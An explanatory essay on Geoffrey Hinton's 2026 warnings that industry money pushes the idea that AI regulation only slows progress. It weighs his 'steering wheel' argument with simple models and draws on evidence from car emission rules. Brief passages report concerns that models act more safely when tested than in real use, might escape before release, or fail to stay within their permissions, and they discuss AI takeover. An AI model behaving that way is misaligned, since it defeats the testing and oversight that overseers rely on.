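# Geoffrey Hinton's Geneva warning about industry money and the claim that AI regulation slows progress

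## What Hinton said in Geneva

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and it learns as a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections. Hinton worked at Google for a decade and left in May 2023. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, listed among his reasons his age and a change of mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. According to Arab News' *‘Godfather of AI’ urges governments to stop machine takeover of society* (2023), he also left to speak more freely about the dangers. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, as Lichtenberg noted in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026).

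On 21 April 2026, Hinton spoke by video link to the Digital World Conference in Geneva. He warned that huge investments were going into convincing the public that regulating AI means slowing progress. He said opponents of regulation think of it as a brake, and that they want a fast car with no steering wheel. The view he was attacking, which presents AI regulation mainly as a loss of speed, innovation or national advantage, can be called the slowdown frame.

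### The conference

The UN Research Institute for Social Development and the World Digital Technology Academy, an international non-governmental organisation, organised the event. The registration page, the United Nations' *2026 Digital World Conference (DWC)* (2026), listed it under the title "Digital Technology for Social Development" at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva seat. The UN's news service used a narrower title, "AI for Social Development", which fits the programme it described. Okic reported in *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer* that sessions covered AI in social protection, labour markets, education and the shift to green energy. Participants wanted protection for vulnerable groups and a fairer sharing of the gains.

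A UN commission on science and technology met the same week as Hinton's talk. At that meeting, the acting head of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, warned that a few economies and firms hold most of the capacity to build AI. The day after Hinton's talk, a new UN scientific panel on AI held its first in-person meeting in Madrid. Its findings were to inform a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in July.

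Most of Hinton's audience already favoured rules of some kind. According to the news agency AFP, they complained that technical advances and commercial uses dominate the global debate about AI and crowd out discussion of its social effects. Hinton spoke at the end of the day.

### What the reporters wrote down

Two accounts report the substance of the talk, one by AFP and one by Okic for UN News. Tuoi Tre News and Digital Journal both published the AFP text as *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026), so they count as a single source. The AFP and UN News accounts both include the steering wheel comparison but otherwise report different parts of the speech.

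| Remark | Form in which it survives | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Huge investments go into convincing the public that regulation means slower progress | Paraphrase | AFP, in Tuoi Tre News |
| Opponents liken unregulated AI to an accelerator and regulation to a brake | Direct quotation | AFP, in Tuoi Tre News |
| They want a very fast car with no steering wheel | Direct quotation | AFP, in Tuoi Tre News; partly in Okic |
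| A car with no brake is in trouble on a hill, and a car with no steering wheel is in worse trouble | Direct quotation | Okic |
| Regulation must provide the steering wheel | Paraphrase | Okic |
| "Maybe one percent" of AI work goes into safety | Quoted figure inside a paraphrase | AFP, in Tuoi Tre News |

Hinton's wording changed quickly in the coverage. Channel Africa's *AI pioneer urges “steering wheel” for AI as UN debates global rules* quotes a tidied version of the car remark that does not match Okic's. The line people are most likely to remember, that regulation is the steering wheel, is Okic's summary. It follows easily enough from what Hinton said, and he has used the image on other occasions, but neither reporter quoted him saying it that way in Geneva.

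### The remark about money

The politically charged part of Hinton's speech was his remark about money, which AFP paraphrased rather than quoted. AFP wrote that "huge investments" were being made to persuade people that rules for AI would hold back progress. "Huge" may be Hinton's word or the agency's. The sentence doesn't name a company, sum, country or medium. AFP also did not report Hinton as saying that these efforts had persuaded the public.

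Hinton had been more specific two months earlier, when he testified on 26 February 2026 to a Canadian Senate committee studying AI. According to the official transcript, the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), he used his opening statement to tell the senators not to simply accept the lobbyists' claim that any regulation will stifle innovation. He later said that the big US technology companies have a powerful lobby, which advertises heavily on the theme that "any regulation will interfere with innovation". His testimony thus identifies who is paying, by what means and for what message, which AFP's sentence does not, though he gave no sum in Ottawa either. He probably had the same spending in mind in Geneva, but this is an inference from one speech to another.

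The word "any" matters because Hinton attributed to the lobby the claim that all regulation harms innovation. A company that argues that one badly drafted rule would slow it down is making a much narrower claim, and it may well be right. The broad claim is easier to refute, and whether the advertisements really make it depends on their text.

In Ottawa, Hinton gave the lobby a different answer. He compared it to oil companies complaining that environmental rules would reduce the amount of oil they could extract. "That's true," he said, "but that doesn't mean you shouldn't have regulations." He accepted there that regulation could slow the industry and argued that it was still justified, whereas his steering wheel comparison disputed that regulation slows progress. The two replies are compatible. Proof that a rule had slowed AI development would count against the idea that regulation only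 steers, but it wouldn't affect the oil comparison.

His warning, then, bundles together four claims that need separate evidence:

- Somebody is spending large sums to influence opinion about AI regulation.
- The money pays for the slowdown frame in particular.
- The message persuades people.
- The message is false.

AFP's paraphrase of Hinton covers the industry's spending and its message that regulation slows progress. His car comparison argues that the message is false. He offered no evidence in either report that it has persuaded the public, though his warning about "convincing the public" can sound as if it already has. Each point needs its own evidence. Campaign accounts can establish the spending without showing what the advertisements said, an advertisement can claim that regulation slows progress without changing anyone's mind, and a message can be expensive, widely believed and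 still true.

### Where such money goes, and what it is for

Since Hinton's complaint in Ottawa was about the United States, some American legal terms are needed to follow the money.

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise unlimited sums from individuals and companies and spend unlimited sums on elections. It may not give money to a candidate's campaign or coordinate its spending with one, so it buys its own advertisements for or against candidates. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes the reports. AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network, in August 2025.

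A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the US tax code, is a nonprofit that may campaign on issues without publicly naming its donors. It can lobby without limit, and it can take part in elections as long as they are not its main activity. Its advertisements typically urge viewers to support or oppose a bill without asking them to vote for a candidate. Political operators often run a super PAC and a 501(c)(4) group side by side. If the nonprofit gives money to the super PAC, the published report lists the nonprofit as the donor, and the people who funded it can remain anonymous. This makes Hinton's remark harder to test, because general issue advertising, the spending that best fits "convincing the public", also leaves the least detailed public record.

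Much of the argument in Washington concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can preempt mildly, by setting a minimum standard and letting states go further. It can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all, with or without strong federal rules to replace theirs. The industry calls the current mix of state AI laws a patchwork. An advertisement that attacks the patchwork and asks for one national standard does not, on its face, oppose regulation. Whether it fits Hinton's description depends on what the national standard would contain.

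The disputed rules often apply specifically to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators tend to set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training. California's 2025 law on frontier models set it at more than 10²⁶ operations. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's model falls outside a definition like that, which is relevant to advertisements that warn of burdens on start-ups.

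### The brakes in the headline

UN News ran Okic's article under the headline "Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer." Hinton had said that his opponents compare regulation to brakes. Okic's first sentence correctly conveys his point that regulation provides a steering wheel, but a reader who saw only the headline would think Hinton wants AI to slow down.

The headline has some basis. Hinton did say that a driver with no brake is in trouble on a hill, before adding, "But you're in even more trouble if there's no steering wheel." He did not claim that a car can do without brakes, and nothing in either account rules out slowing AI down where that is the safe thing to do. His comparison separates how fast a technology advances from what people develop it for and use it for, and he objected to people who treat regulation as a matter of speed alone.

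The UN's news service had no evident interest in promoting the industry's view of regulation, and its article was sympathetic to Hinton, yet its headline still used the metaphor of brakes. One headline proves little, but it suggests that people can equate regulating AI with slowing it without any advertiser's help. If that view is already common, it is harder to show that paid persuasion caused it.

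Neither account has Hinton naming a particular law or rule in Geneva. AFP reported a "dire need" for stronger governance frameworks and ethical safeguards, which could cover many different policies. He was more specific in Ottawa, where he told the senators that companies should not release chatbots without very thorough testing, and that the law should require them to disclose which tests they ran and what the results were. He admitted that a country without rules gains a competitive advantage over a country that has them. But he said companies want to sell the same chatbot everywhere, so requirements in Europe and Canada might force the United States to follow. A firm could also respond by withholding a product from the stricter market.

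### Jobs

Much of the Geneva talk, as AFP reported it, was about work. Hinton said people always need more health care, so AI that makes doctors and nurses more productive can lead to more care with the same staff. In call centres, by contrast, he said AI can already do the jobs as well as people and will soon do them better, and no amount of retraining will counter that.

He had learned the distinction partly from his own mistake. When a senator in Ottawa brought up his 2016 prediction about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, Hinton replied that it "didn't come to pass". Hospitals did adopt AI for reading scans, but the number of scans grew, and radiologists now work alongside the software. He called health care an "elastic market", one that absorbs whatever extra service people can supply. His mistake is a reason for caution about the call centres too, since he is again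 predicting how much of a service people will want once it becomes cheap. Still, demand for customer service calls seems unlikely to grow the way demand for medical scans did.

He did not draw this distinction for the longer term. He said a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, would be able to do any intellectual job. New kinds of work might appear, but in his words "AI will be a cheaper way to do them". The usual reassurance, that technology has always created new occupations, holds only if people fill the new ones. He also told the senators that the big companies are spending about a trillion dollars in total on data centres, and that he saw no way to earn it back except by replacing workers. If a large fraction of workers lost their jobs, governments would lose that tax base, and a universal basic income would be hard to pay for.

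This matters more to a conference on social development than the car comparison does, and the two are less closely connected than they might seem. The testing rules he proposed in Ottawa would catch a chatbot that harms its users, but they would not help a call-centre worker replaced by one that passes every test. To steer AI's effects on employment, regulation has to cover taxation and labour law, and neither reporter recorded what he would have governments do in those areas.

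### Living with something more intelligent

Hinton also discussed whether humans can survive alongside superintelligent AI. "We don't know whether we can co-exist," he said, adding that we are building it anyway. He told the conference that humans still have a lot of control and should use it to build such systems so that people can go on existing and live in harmony with them. He was troubled that there are very few cases of "far more intelligent things allowing far less intelligent things to have freedom".

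Hinton has looked to the mother and child as one precedent. A senator in Ottawa reminded him that he had said on CBC Radio days earlier that AI must have something like maternal instincts or humanity risks extinction. She asked how a government might legislate for that. "We don't even know if it is possible," he answered. He said that people know the remedy for climate change (stop burning carbon, plant trees) and only have to apply it, whereas there is no known remedy for superintelligent AI. He wanted governments to push for more research into whether one exists.

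That request differs from a testing requirement. A regulator can demand tests for known dangers, and Hinton said the tests should cover everything we know might go wrong. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, a rule can require companies to look for a way or forbid them to build the system until they find one, and such a ban would clearly slow progress.

### The one percent

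Hinton told the conference that very few resources were going into this problem. AFP then reported his estimate that "maybe one percent" of work on AI was going into making it safer, which he called "crazy". In February, he gave the senators a similar figure, but for the share of AI researchers working on the existential threat, which he put at maybe 1 percent, "maybe less".

AFP's paraphrase is considerably broader than Hinton's Ottawa remark. "Making it safer" could cover everything from stopping a chatbot encouraging self-harm to protecting a model from hackers, and the existential threat is a small part of that. "Work on AI" could mean labour, publications or spending, whereas in Ottawa he was counting people. Since the Geneva remark directly followed his comments about coexistence, he may well have meant the existential threat both times, and AFP's wording broadened it. In that case,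 a company could show that it spends much more than 1 percent on safety in the wide sense without contradicting him.

Three things could be counted, and each would give a different share. The first is research papers, which are public and easy to search. But the total depends on whether a hospital's study that merely uses AI counts as AI research. A search for "safety" will also include papers on self-driving cars and miss work the laboratories don't publish.

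Staff numbers would come closer to what Hinton told the senators, but safety staff are hard to count because much of the work has two purposes. Training a model to follow instructions, for instance, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company that wants to look responsible can count all the engineers who do this as safety staff, while a critic can count none of them.

Safety's share is smallest when measured by money, because data centres cost so much. One percent of the trillion dollars that Hinton mentioned in Ottawa would be $10 billion, a vast sum for a field whose main expenses are salaries and computing time. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year and employs 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on safety, including 10 on keeping control of superintelligent systems, and each safety researcher costs $2 million a year, computing included. Someone could then truthfully give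 safety's share as 5 percent of researchers or 1 percent of spending. Counting only the work on control of superintelligent systems, the share could be given as 1 percent of researchers or 0.2 percent of spending.

Hinton gave no count to support his estimate, which he qualified with "maybe." It is best taken as an experienced researcher's impression of how few colleagues work on the problem he worries about most. It is also a complaint about direction, in the sense of his car comparison, because it concerns what AI researchers work on. But if the invented laboratory moved 90 more researchers to the control of superintelligent systems, all from the teams that make its models more capable, the share working on control would rise from 1 percent to 10. Those teams would then probably advance more slowly unless the laboratory hired more people.

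## The argument that regulation steers rather than brakes

In 2026 Hinton gave at least three different answers to the complaint that regulation slows AI down. In February he conceded the point to the Canadian senators with his comparison to oil companies. Some time before mid-June, on Alex Kantrowitz's podcast *Big Technology*, he called the claim that regulation would act as a brake "nonsense", according to the newsletter essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. "Progress is like the accelerator, but regulation is the steering wheel," he said. On 28 July he told US state legislators that regulation makes progress happen "in the right direction".

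### Conceding a slowdown and denying one

If a testing law delayed every new chatbot by three months, Hinton's February reply would still hold, as long as the tests prevented enough harm to justify the wait. But the delay would contradict his podcast reply, in which he denied a slowdown, at least on a plain reading. That denial invites the industry to look for a delay, and it will probably find one.

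The July wording avoids the problem by changing what counts as progress. If a product that harms people isn't progress, a rule that keeps it off the market doesn't slow progress. This argument rests on a definition, so no measurement could refute it. That is also its weakness, because the same rule will usually delay some useful products too, and legislators can't use a definition to estimate how many.

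Hinton's car comparison makes it look easier than it is to deny that regulation slows progress. The accelerator and steering wheel are separate controls, and a driver can use one without the other. In Geneva, Digital Journal (2026) reported, Hinton had attributed the accelerator image to his opponents, as their description of unregulated AI. On the podcast, he used it himself to describe progress. But drivers slow down for bends because they can't steer much at high speed, so even in his comparison, steering can involve some loss of speed.

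Hinton concedes more than he needs to with his oil comparison. Environmental rules are often meant to reduce oil extraction, since burning the oil does the damage. He doesn't see AI that way. Later in the same hearing, according to the Senate of Canada transcript, when a senator asked what might limit the pace of AI development, he said, "I don't believe in slowing it down." He doubted that anyone could, because AI has so many good uses in health care, education and almost every industry. His example of a technology that governments might have held back was the hydrogen bomb, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had opposed because "it's only good for blowing things up".

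Taken together, these remarks best fit the position that regulation exists to change the direction of AI development, and that it may slow progress somewhat but is worth the delay. This is a weaker claim than "nonsense" and much easier to defend.

### Why advertising to the public worries him

Senator Paulette Senior told Hinton in Ottawa that most people seemed unaware of what the committee was discussing, and asked which countries were preparing their citizens well. Hinton named none, and said he now sees his own role as "getting the public to understand what AI is and what the dangers are".

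Hinton took the reasoning from climate policy. He said energy companies could get governments to do what they wanted until people understood that burning carbon was changing the climate. Voters then put pressure on politicians too, which counterbalanced the companies' pressure. He thinks AI is still at the earlier stage, in which technology companies press politicians and the public will not press back until it understands what is going on. He wondered whether the companies had "got to" the governor of California, who vetoed a safety bill in 2024.

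A senator read back to Hinton his remark to the BBC that only government regulation can force the big companies to do more safety research. On Hinton's account, then, voters must understand the danger before they will press for regulation, governments won't regulate without that pressure, and companies won't do more safety research without regulation.

If he is right, an advertisement that convinces voters that every rule slows progress weakens public pressure for regulation, even if no politician ever sees it. Private lobbying adds to the industry's own pressure on politicians but can't do this. That would explain why he singled out advertisements in Ottawa, and why in Geneva he spoke of money going into convincing the public.

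His only evidence for this theory is an analogy, and it is less encouraging than he made it sound. He admitted that energy companies "can still mislead the public a lot". Climate campaigners could also demand something specific, whereas he says nobody knows the remedy for superintelligent AI. He welcomed young people's anxiety about jobs because he thought it would make them press politicians to act. But people who fear for their jobs may well demand job protection or new taxes, and show little interest in how companies test chatbots.

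### The argument step by step

Hinton has never set out his case as a formal argument. Pieced together from the Senate testimony and the podcast, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can do a great deal of good and a great deal of harm, and the mix depends on what companies build and what people use it for.
2. Without regulation, companies build what pays.
3. Some of what pays is bad for people.
4. Regulation can change what pays, or forbid the worst of it, and so improve the mix.
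5. Regulators can tell well enough which changes would improve it.
6. The improvement is worth more than any speed the rules cost.
7. Therefore governments should regulate AI.

He argued openly for the first four steps. He told the senators that AI is intrinsically "not good or bad" and that the problems come from a profit-driven system without proper regulation.

Hinton based step 2 partly on the law. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on corporate responsibility* quotes him saying on a podcast that companies, as he understood it, have a legal duty to try to maximise profits for shareholders and no matching duty to avoid wiping out humanity. This overstates the law. US courts give directors wide latitude, and Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Competition can support step 2 instead. Hinton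 said on the same podcast that Anthropic "is now caught in a bind", because it has to raise money to keep up with its rivals and so struggles to hold on to its original aim.

He used social media as his example for step 3. He thinks the internet was on the whole good for society, and he doesn't object to people having made fortunes from it. Social media also looked promising, but it soon became fairly clear that its effects were mainly negative, and he thinks governments should then have stopped people from getting rich that way. Step 4 is his general remedy. He said he believes in capitalism, but that it "needs to be directed" by regulations that let people make a lot of money only by doing things that are good for others.

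He mostly took step 5 for granted. The dispute about brakes is about step 6. If regulation doesn't slow progress, as the word "nonsense" implies, step 6 is true of any rule that improves the mix even slightly. Otherwise, someone has to weigh the lost speed against the improvement in the mix.

### Speed and direction in numbers

In a deliberately crude model, the comparison depends on the speed of AI development, *s*, measured in units of work per year, and the share of that work that benefits people, *p*. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, harms them, and each unit of harmful work does as much harm as a unit of beneficial work does good. The net value of a year's work is then *sp* − *s*(1 − *p*), or *s*(2*p* − 1).

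Suppose the speed is 100 and the beneficial share is 0.7. That gives 70 units of benefit and 30 of harm, for a net value of 40. If a government rule cuts the speed to 90 and does nothing else, the net value falls to 36, and the industry's complaint is fair. If the rule also raises the beneficial share to 0.85, the net value rises to 63. The rule breaks even at a share of about 0.722, so moving little more than 2 percent of the work from harmful to beneficial makes up for losing a tenth of the speed.

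Costlier rules have to steer much better. Starting again from a share of 0.7:

| Speed lost | Beneficial share needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.72 |
| 25 percent | 0.77 |
| 50 percent | 0.90 |
| 60 percent | 1.00 |

A rule that costs more than 60 percent of the speed can't pay for itself here, even if it eliminates every harmful use.

The share of AI work that is already beneficial matters as much as the rule itself. An optimist who puts that share at 95 percent would put the value without the rule at 90 (95 minus 5). A rule that slowed the work by 10 percent would then have to make all the remaining work beneficial just to break even. The optimist and Hinton could agree on how much a rule would slow AI, and agree that it would prevent some harm, but still disagree about whether to pass it. Some of the disagreement over whether regulation steers or brakes is probably about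 how beneficial AI is now.

When the good share is below 0.5, slowing down improves the net value even without steering. With a share of 0.4 and a speed of 100, the net value is −20. Cutting the speed to 90 raises it to −18, and stopping would bring it to zero. Hinton's example of the hydrogen bomb falls in this range because, by his account, it has no good uses.

Braking helps when the share falls below 0.5, assuming that harms and benefits are the same size. If each unit of harm counts three times as much as a unit of benefit, the threshold rises to 0.75. The original industry, with its share of 0.7, then has a net value of −20, and a plain brake would help.

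Nobody has measured *s* or *p*, and *p* would be hard to define because the same AI system can help both doctors and fraudsters. But the model shows that neither proof of a slowdown nor proof that a rule prevented some harm settles the matter.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In these calculations, later benefits can make up for earlier harm. This is reasonable for a bad product that a company can withdraw, but not if people lose control of a superintelligent AI, because nobody may be left to enjoy the benefits.

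To allow for this, the model can include a yearly chance of a disaster that ends all further gains. With the original value of 40 a year and a 2 percent chance of disaster each year, the expected total over all future years is 40 ÷ 0.02, or 2,000. Braking without steering would lower the yearly value to 36, but the slower pace might give researchers time to halve the chance of disaster. The expected total would then be 36 ÷ 0.01, or 3,600, even though the same cut in speed was purely a loss in the simpler model.

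A lot depends on that supposition. If the danger comes from reaching a certain level of capability, however long that takes, slower development only postpones it, unless safety research gains ground in the meantime. Hinton described a race between the two to senators in Ottawa. If researchers don't find a solution before AI becomes more intelligent than people, he said, "I think we're toast." Slowing AI development would help them find one in time, as would speeding up safety research. Speed itself therefore matters for the danger that worries him most, which is hard to reconcile with his telling the same senators that he didn't believe in slowing AI down. Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that he had joined those calls by September.

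### The rules he wants

Hinton's main demand in Ottawa was for thorough testing and published results. His examples of what to test were whether a chatbot encourages children to kill themselves, whether it will explain how to make a bomb, and how easily a user can trick it into ignoring its training to refuse. He said that releasing a chatbot without very extensive tests for encouraging suicide "ought to be a crime". He also asked for more research on superintelligent AI and relayed, with apparent approval, Bill Gates's suggestion of taxing AI agents that replace workers.

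In October, Hinton went further and called for an approval system like the one for medicines, speaking on Nayeema Raza's podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). A drug company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug, and Hinton thinks AI companies should face at least that requirement. The idea may have come from a closed briefing for US senators that he had recently attended, according to a Chinese summary of the interview (虎嗅网, 2026, *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告*). This was presumably the private briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders planned for 16 September (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

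Requiring approval is a much bigger step than requiring testing. A testing law produces information but lets the company decide what to do about a bad result. Under an approval law, a regulator can refuse a product, and the developer must show that it is safe even if no one has shown that it is dangerous. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, OpenAI's chief executive urged lawmakers in June to reject approvals before release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead.

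In terms of the model, a rule steers if it raises the beneficial share and brakes if it lowers the speed. Most of Hinton's proposals would do both:

| Proposal | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough testing before release | Both | Release waits for the tests, and developers have a reason to fix what fails |
| Publication of tests and results | Steering | It adds little delay once the tests exist, and customers can compare products |
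| Criminal penalties for skipping suicide tests | Both, mainly steering | It targets one known harm, though cautious firms may delay other releases too |
| More research on controlling superintelligent AI | Steering, unless it draws on the same staff and computers | New money adds to research, while compulsion may divert it |
| A tax on AI agents that replace workers | Both | It slows the replacement of workers and favours tools that help them |
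| Approval before release | Both, with the strongest brake | The product stays off the market until the regulator agrees |

Publication is the only proposal that comes close to steering AI development without slowing it, and it is also the mildest. The proposals that could prevent the most harm mostly work by making companies wait.

A demand Hinton made in 2025 shows how quickly steering turns into braking. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he said companies should devote "like a third" of their computing power to safety research, though he did not propose a law. CBS News asked the laboratories what share they currently spend, and none gave a number. If the share is 3 percent, a laboratory that raised it to a third without buying more computers would have about 31 percent less computing power for everything else. If speed fell by the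 same percentage, which is probably too pessimistic, the beneficial share in the model would have to rise from 0.7 to about 0.79 to make up for it.

Some companies already hold back products whose behavior concerns them. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) noted that shortly before Hinton's October interview, OpenAI had shelved its newest model because tests raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. The company applied this brake without a regulator. An approval system would matter most when a company saw similar results and wanted to release its model anyway.

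Approval before release would not cover dangers that arise earlier. When Raza asked whether a model too dangerous to release could escape by itself, Hinton gave no definite answer. According to 虎嗅网's summary, he said that a model does nothing as a stored file and that the risk begins when the company runs it, for example to test it. A drug stored in a laboratory doesn't pose that risk. If a model can be dangerous before it is ready for approval, the regulator needs some authority over what companies do in-house, which would slow them more than the approval Hinton described.

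### Regulators may not know the right direction

The steering argument assumes that regulators can foresee where AI is heading, and Hinton's own remarks give his critics good grounds to question that. He told the senators that predicting a fast-moving technology is like looking into fog, where the next short stretch is clear but nobody knows anything about what lies beyond it. Ten years ago, not even enthusiasts like him would have predicted today's language models. He also called himself "a complete amateur at policy".

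A badly aimed rule is worse than one that just slows progress. In the model, a rule that only cuts the speed to 90 leaves a value of 36. If the rule also lowers the beneficial share from 0.7 to 0.65, the value falls to 27. A testing law could have this effect if it pushed careful firms out of medicine, where the tests would be demanding, and into entertainment.

The best reply is that a regulator can rule out some bad destinations without knowing the best one. Regulators don't need a forecast to decide that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a child to commit suicide. Requiring companies to publish test results takes even less foresight, because customers, researchers and journalists can then judge for themselves. Uncertainty about AI's future is a reason to favour narrow rules about present harms, which legislators can revise as they learn more. Similarly, in Hinton's account of social media,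 the harm became visible after a while, and governments could have acted then.

This reply works for harms that people can recognise and reverse. It does little for superintelligent AI. Hinton says that nobody knows the solution, and waiting until the harm is visible would defeat the purpose of regulation. The only way to steer in that case is to fund research into where AI development leads.

Regulators also need tests that reveal how a model will behave in use. In Ottawa, Hinton spoke of the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. He said that people change their behaviour when they know someone is testing them, but that researchers can freeze an AI's connection strengths and measure its biases. By October, according to 虎嗅网, he was concerned that models might behave more safely in tests than in real use. A frozen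 model can't learn anything new, but it may still recognise a test from the way the questions are phrased. A regulator who relied on such a test could approve a dangerous product in the belief that it was safe.

Sometimes regulators know the danger and exempt it anyway. Hinton complained that the European rules exclude military uses of AI because countries with arms industries don't want limits on making swarms of drones. Better information wouldn't end this exemption, though public pressure might, according to Hinton's theory. But voters who fear a foreign army may side with the arms makers.

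### Rivals abroad may not follow

Hinton's main answer to foreign competition, which he gave in Ottawa, is that Canada, Europe, South Korea and others can make testing a condition of entry to their markets. This is a decent answer for consumer products, but a weak one for a foreign military programme or a company content to sell only at home.

The model helps show when foreign competition defeats the purpose of a rule. If two countries each do 50 units of work with a beneficial share of 0.7, each produces a value of 20, for a total of 40. Suppose one of them passes a rule that raises its share to 0.85, and half of its work moves to the other country as a result. The regulated country now does 25 units, worth 17.5, and the other does 75, worth 30. The total has risen to 47.5, even though the regulated country has lost half its industry and some of its own benefit.

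The result changes if the rival is worse at choosing what to build. If its share is 0.5, its work is worth nothing on balance, and the total falls from 20 before the rule to 17.5 after half the regulated country's work has moved. So for the world as a whole, losing work to a rival makes a good rule bad only if people there will use AI considerably worse. Politicians who say that regulation would hand the lead to China usually have this in mind, and it is a claim about direction, which Hinton says the industry ignores. A government that counts only its own country's gains will object much sooner, since those gains fell from 20 to 17.5 even in the first example.

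Hinton thinks countries will cooperate where their interests align and only pretend to where they don't. He expects them to pretend on cyberattacks, election interference and autonomous weapons, but to cooperate on keeping terrorists from making viruses and on preventing AI from taking over, much as the United States and the Soviet Union worked to avoid nuclear war. He said any government that discovered how to prevent a takeover would gladly tell the others.

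That last prediction is plausible, because a government gives up very little by sharing such a discovery, whereas it loses its lead by slowing down. Two governments can both fear a takeover and still race, each hoping the other will stop first. In October Hinton said a complete halt is unrealistic because some companies and countries would be willing to slow down and others wouldn't. They would be similarly reluctant to accept an approval system that held back one country's models for a year.

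### Large firms can afford the rules more easily

Hinton put the cost of convincing the FDA at around a billion dollars per drug, 凤凰网 reported. That is 0.1% of the roughly trillion dollars he says the big companies are jointly investing in data centres, but 20 times the funds of a start-up with $50 million in the bank. If approving an AI model cost anything like that, a rule meant to restrain the big companies would also protect them from competition and make it easier for them to set the direction of the whole field. Hinton knows that the burden extends beyond the biggest companies, and he told the senators that friends of his with a chatbot company wouldn't like what he was saying about testing.

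The billion was Hinton's figure for drugs, which need long trials on human patients, and he didn't estimate the cost for AI. Small firms already face a much higher barrier in the cost of chips. One of his students could have 100 specialised AI chips to himself at the Vector Institute, a research centre in Toronto, but he left to work for Elon Musk and could then use 100,000. A firm that can't afford the chips to train a leading model won't get as far as seeking approval. Legislators can therefore exempt small developers, as California does with its computation threshold, without losing much of the rule's effect.

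The big companies don't act as though approval would benefit them either. Altman opposed it, and CBS News found that the laboratories supported regulation in general but had mostly opposed the regulations lawmakers had put forward. Hinton made the same complaint in October. This is some evidence against the idea that strict rules benefit the big companies, but it isn't decisive, because a company may oppose a rule that hurts it a little even if the rule hurts its smaller rivals more.

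The exemption for small developers has a weakness that Hinton's own research helps explain. In the October interview he described distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's detailed outputs and gains much of its ability at far lower cost. A threshold based on training computation could miss a small model that had learned dangerous skills this way. A regulator could close the gap by testing what a model can do, regardless of its training cost, but start-ups would then also have to pay for tests unless the government did.

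## What regulation did to innovation in cars, drugs and mobile apps

If regulation generally slows progress, the loss should be visible in industries that governments have regulated for years. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen pointed out in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023) that most research deals with the immediate costs and benefits of rules, and relatively few studies examine their effect on innovation. The results of those studies differ considerably between industries.

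### Car exhausts and airbags

In 1961 the US car industry voluntarily fitted new cars in California with a device that reduced the fumes escaping from the engine. It then made little effort to develop further controls, according to Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*. The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975 than in 1970, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides due a year later. These limits went beyond what engineers then thought achievable, and economists call such a rule technology-forcing. Manufacturers were free to choose what equipment they used to meet them.

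Manufacturers fought the standards and won several delays. The hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the other two in 1981, and Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0. The original timetable may have been too tight, though delays won by lobbying are weak evidence of that. By 1975, carmakers had introduced catalytic converters, which clean exhaust chemically. Standards that regulators completed in 1999 required hydrocarbon emissions 98 percent below those of a 1965 car without emission controls.

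Lee and colleagues compared patents on emission control technology from 1970 to 1998 with the timing and strictness of the emission standards. They concluded that the standards spurred innovation, and that American firms became more innovative relative to foreign firms selling in the United States. The published version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), found that both carmakers and their suppliers introduced more advanced controls.

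This is good evidence that regulation can redirect innovation. Without a rule, there was little reason to invent a cleaner exhaust, because few drivers would pay extra for something that mostly benefits other people. The evidence is much weaker on how regulation affects the rate of innovation. Engineers working on catalysts weren't available for other projects, and a count of emission patents doesn't show what the industry failed to invent in the meantime or how much the equipment added to the price of a car. Supporters of the "Porter hypothesis", named after the economist Michael Porter, hold that well-designed rules can prompt enough innovation to pay for themselves. Critics whom Lee and colleagues cite reply that the costs far exceed any such savings.

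Oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s, which makes the effect of regulation harder to isolate. *Fueling the innovative process* cites earlier research in which jumps in the price of petrol led to significantly more patent applications for internal combustion engines. Expensive petrol gives carmakers a reason to save fuel, but no obvious reason to fit a catalytic converter, so it probably explains the engine patents better than the emission patents. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016), work on emission control later gained its own momentum. By the 1980s it had become an interesting engineering problem and brought more electronics into cars. Regulation started that work but was not the only cause of the innovation that followed.

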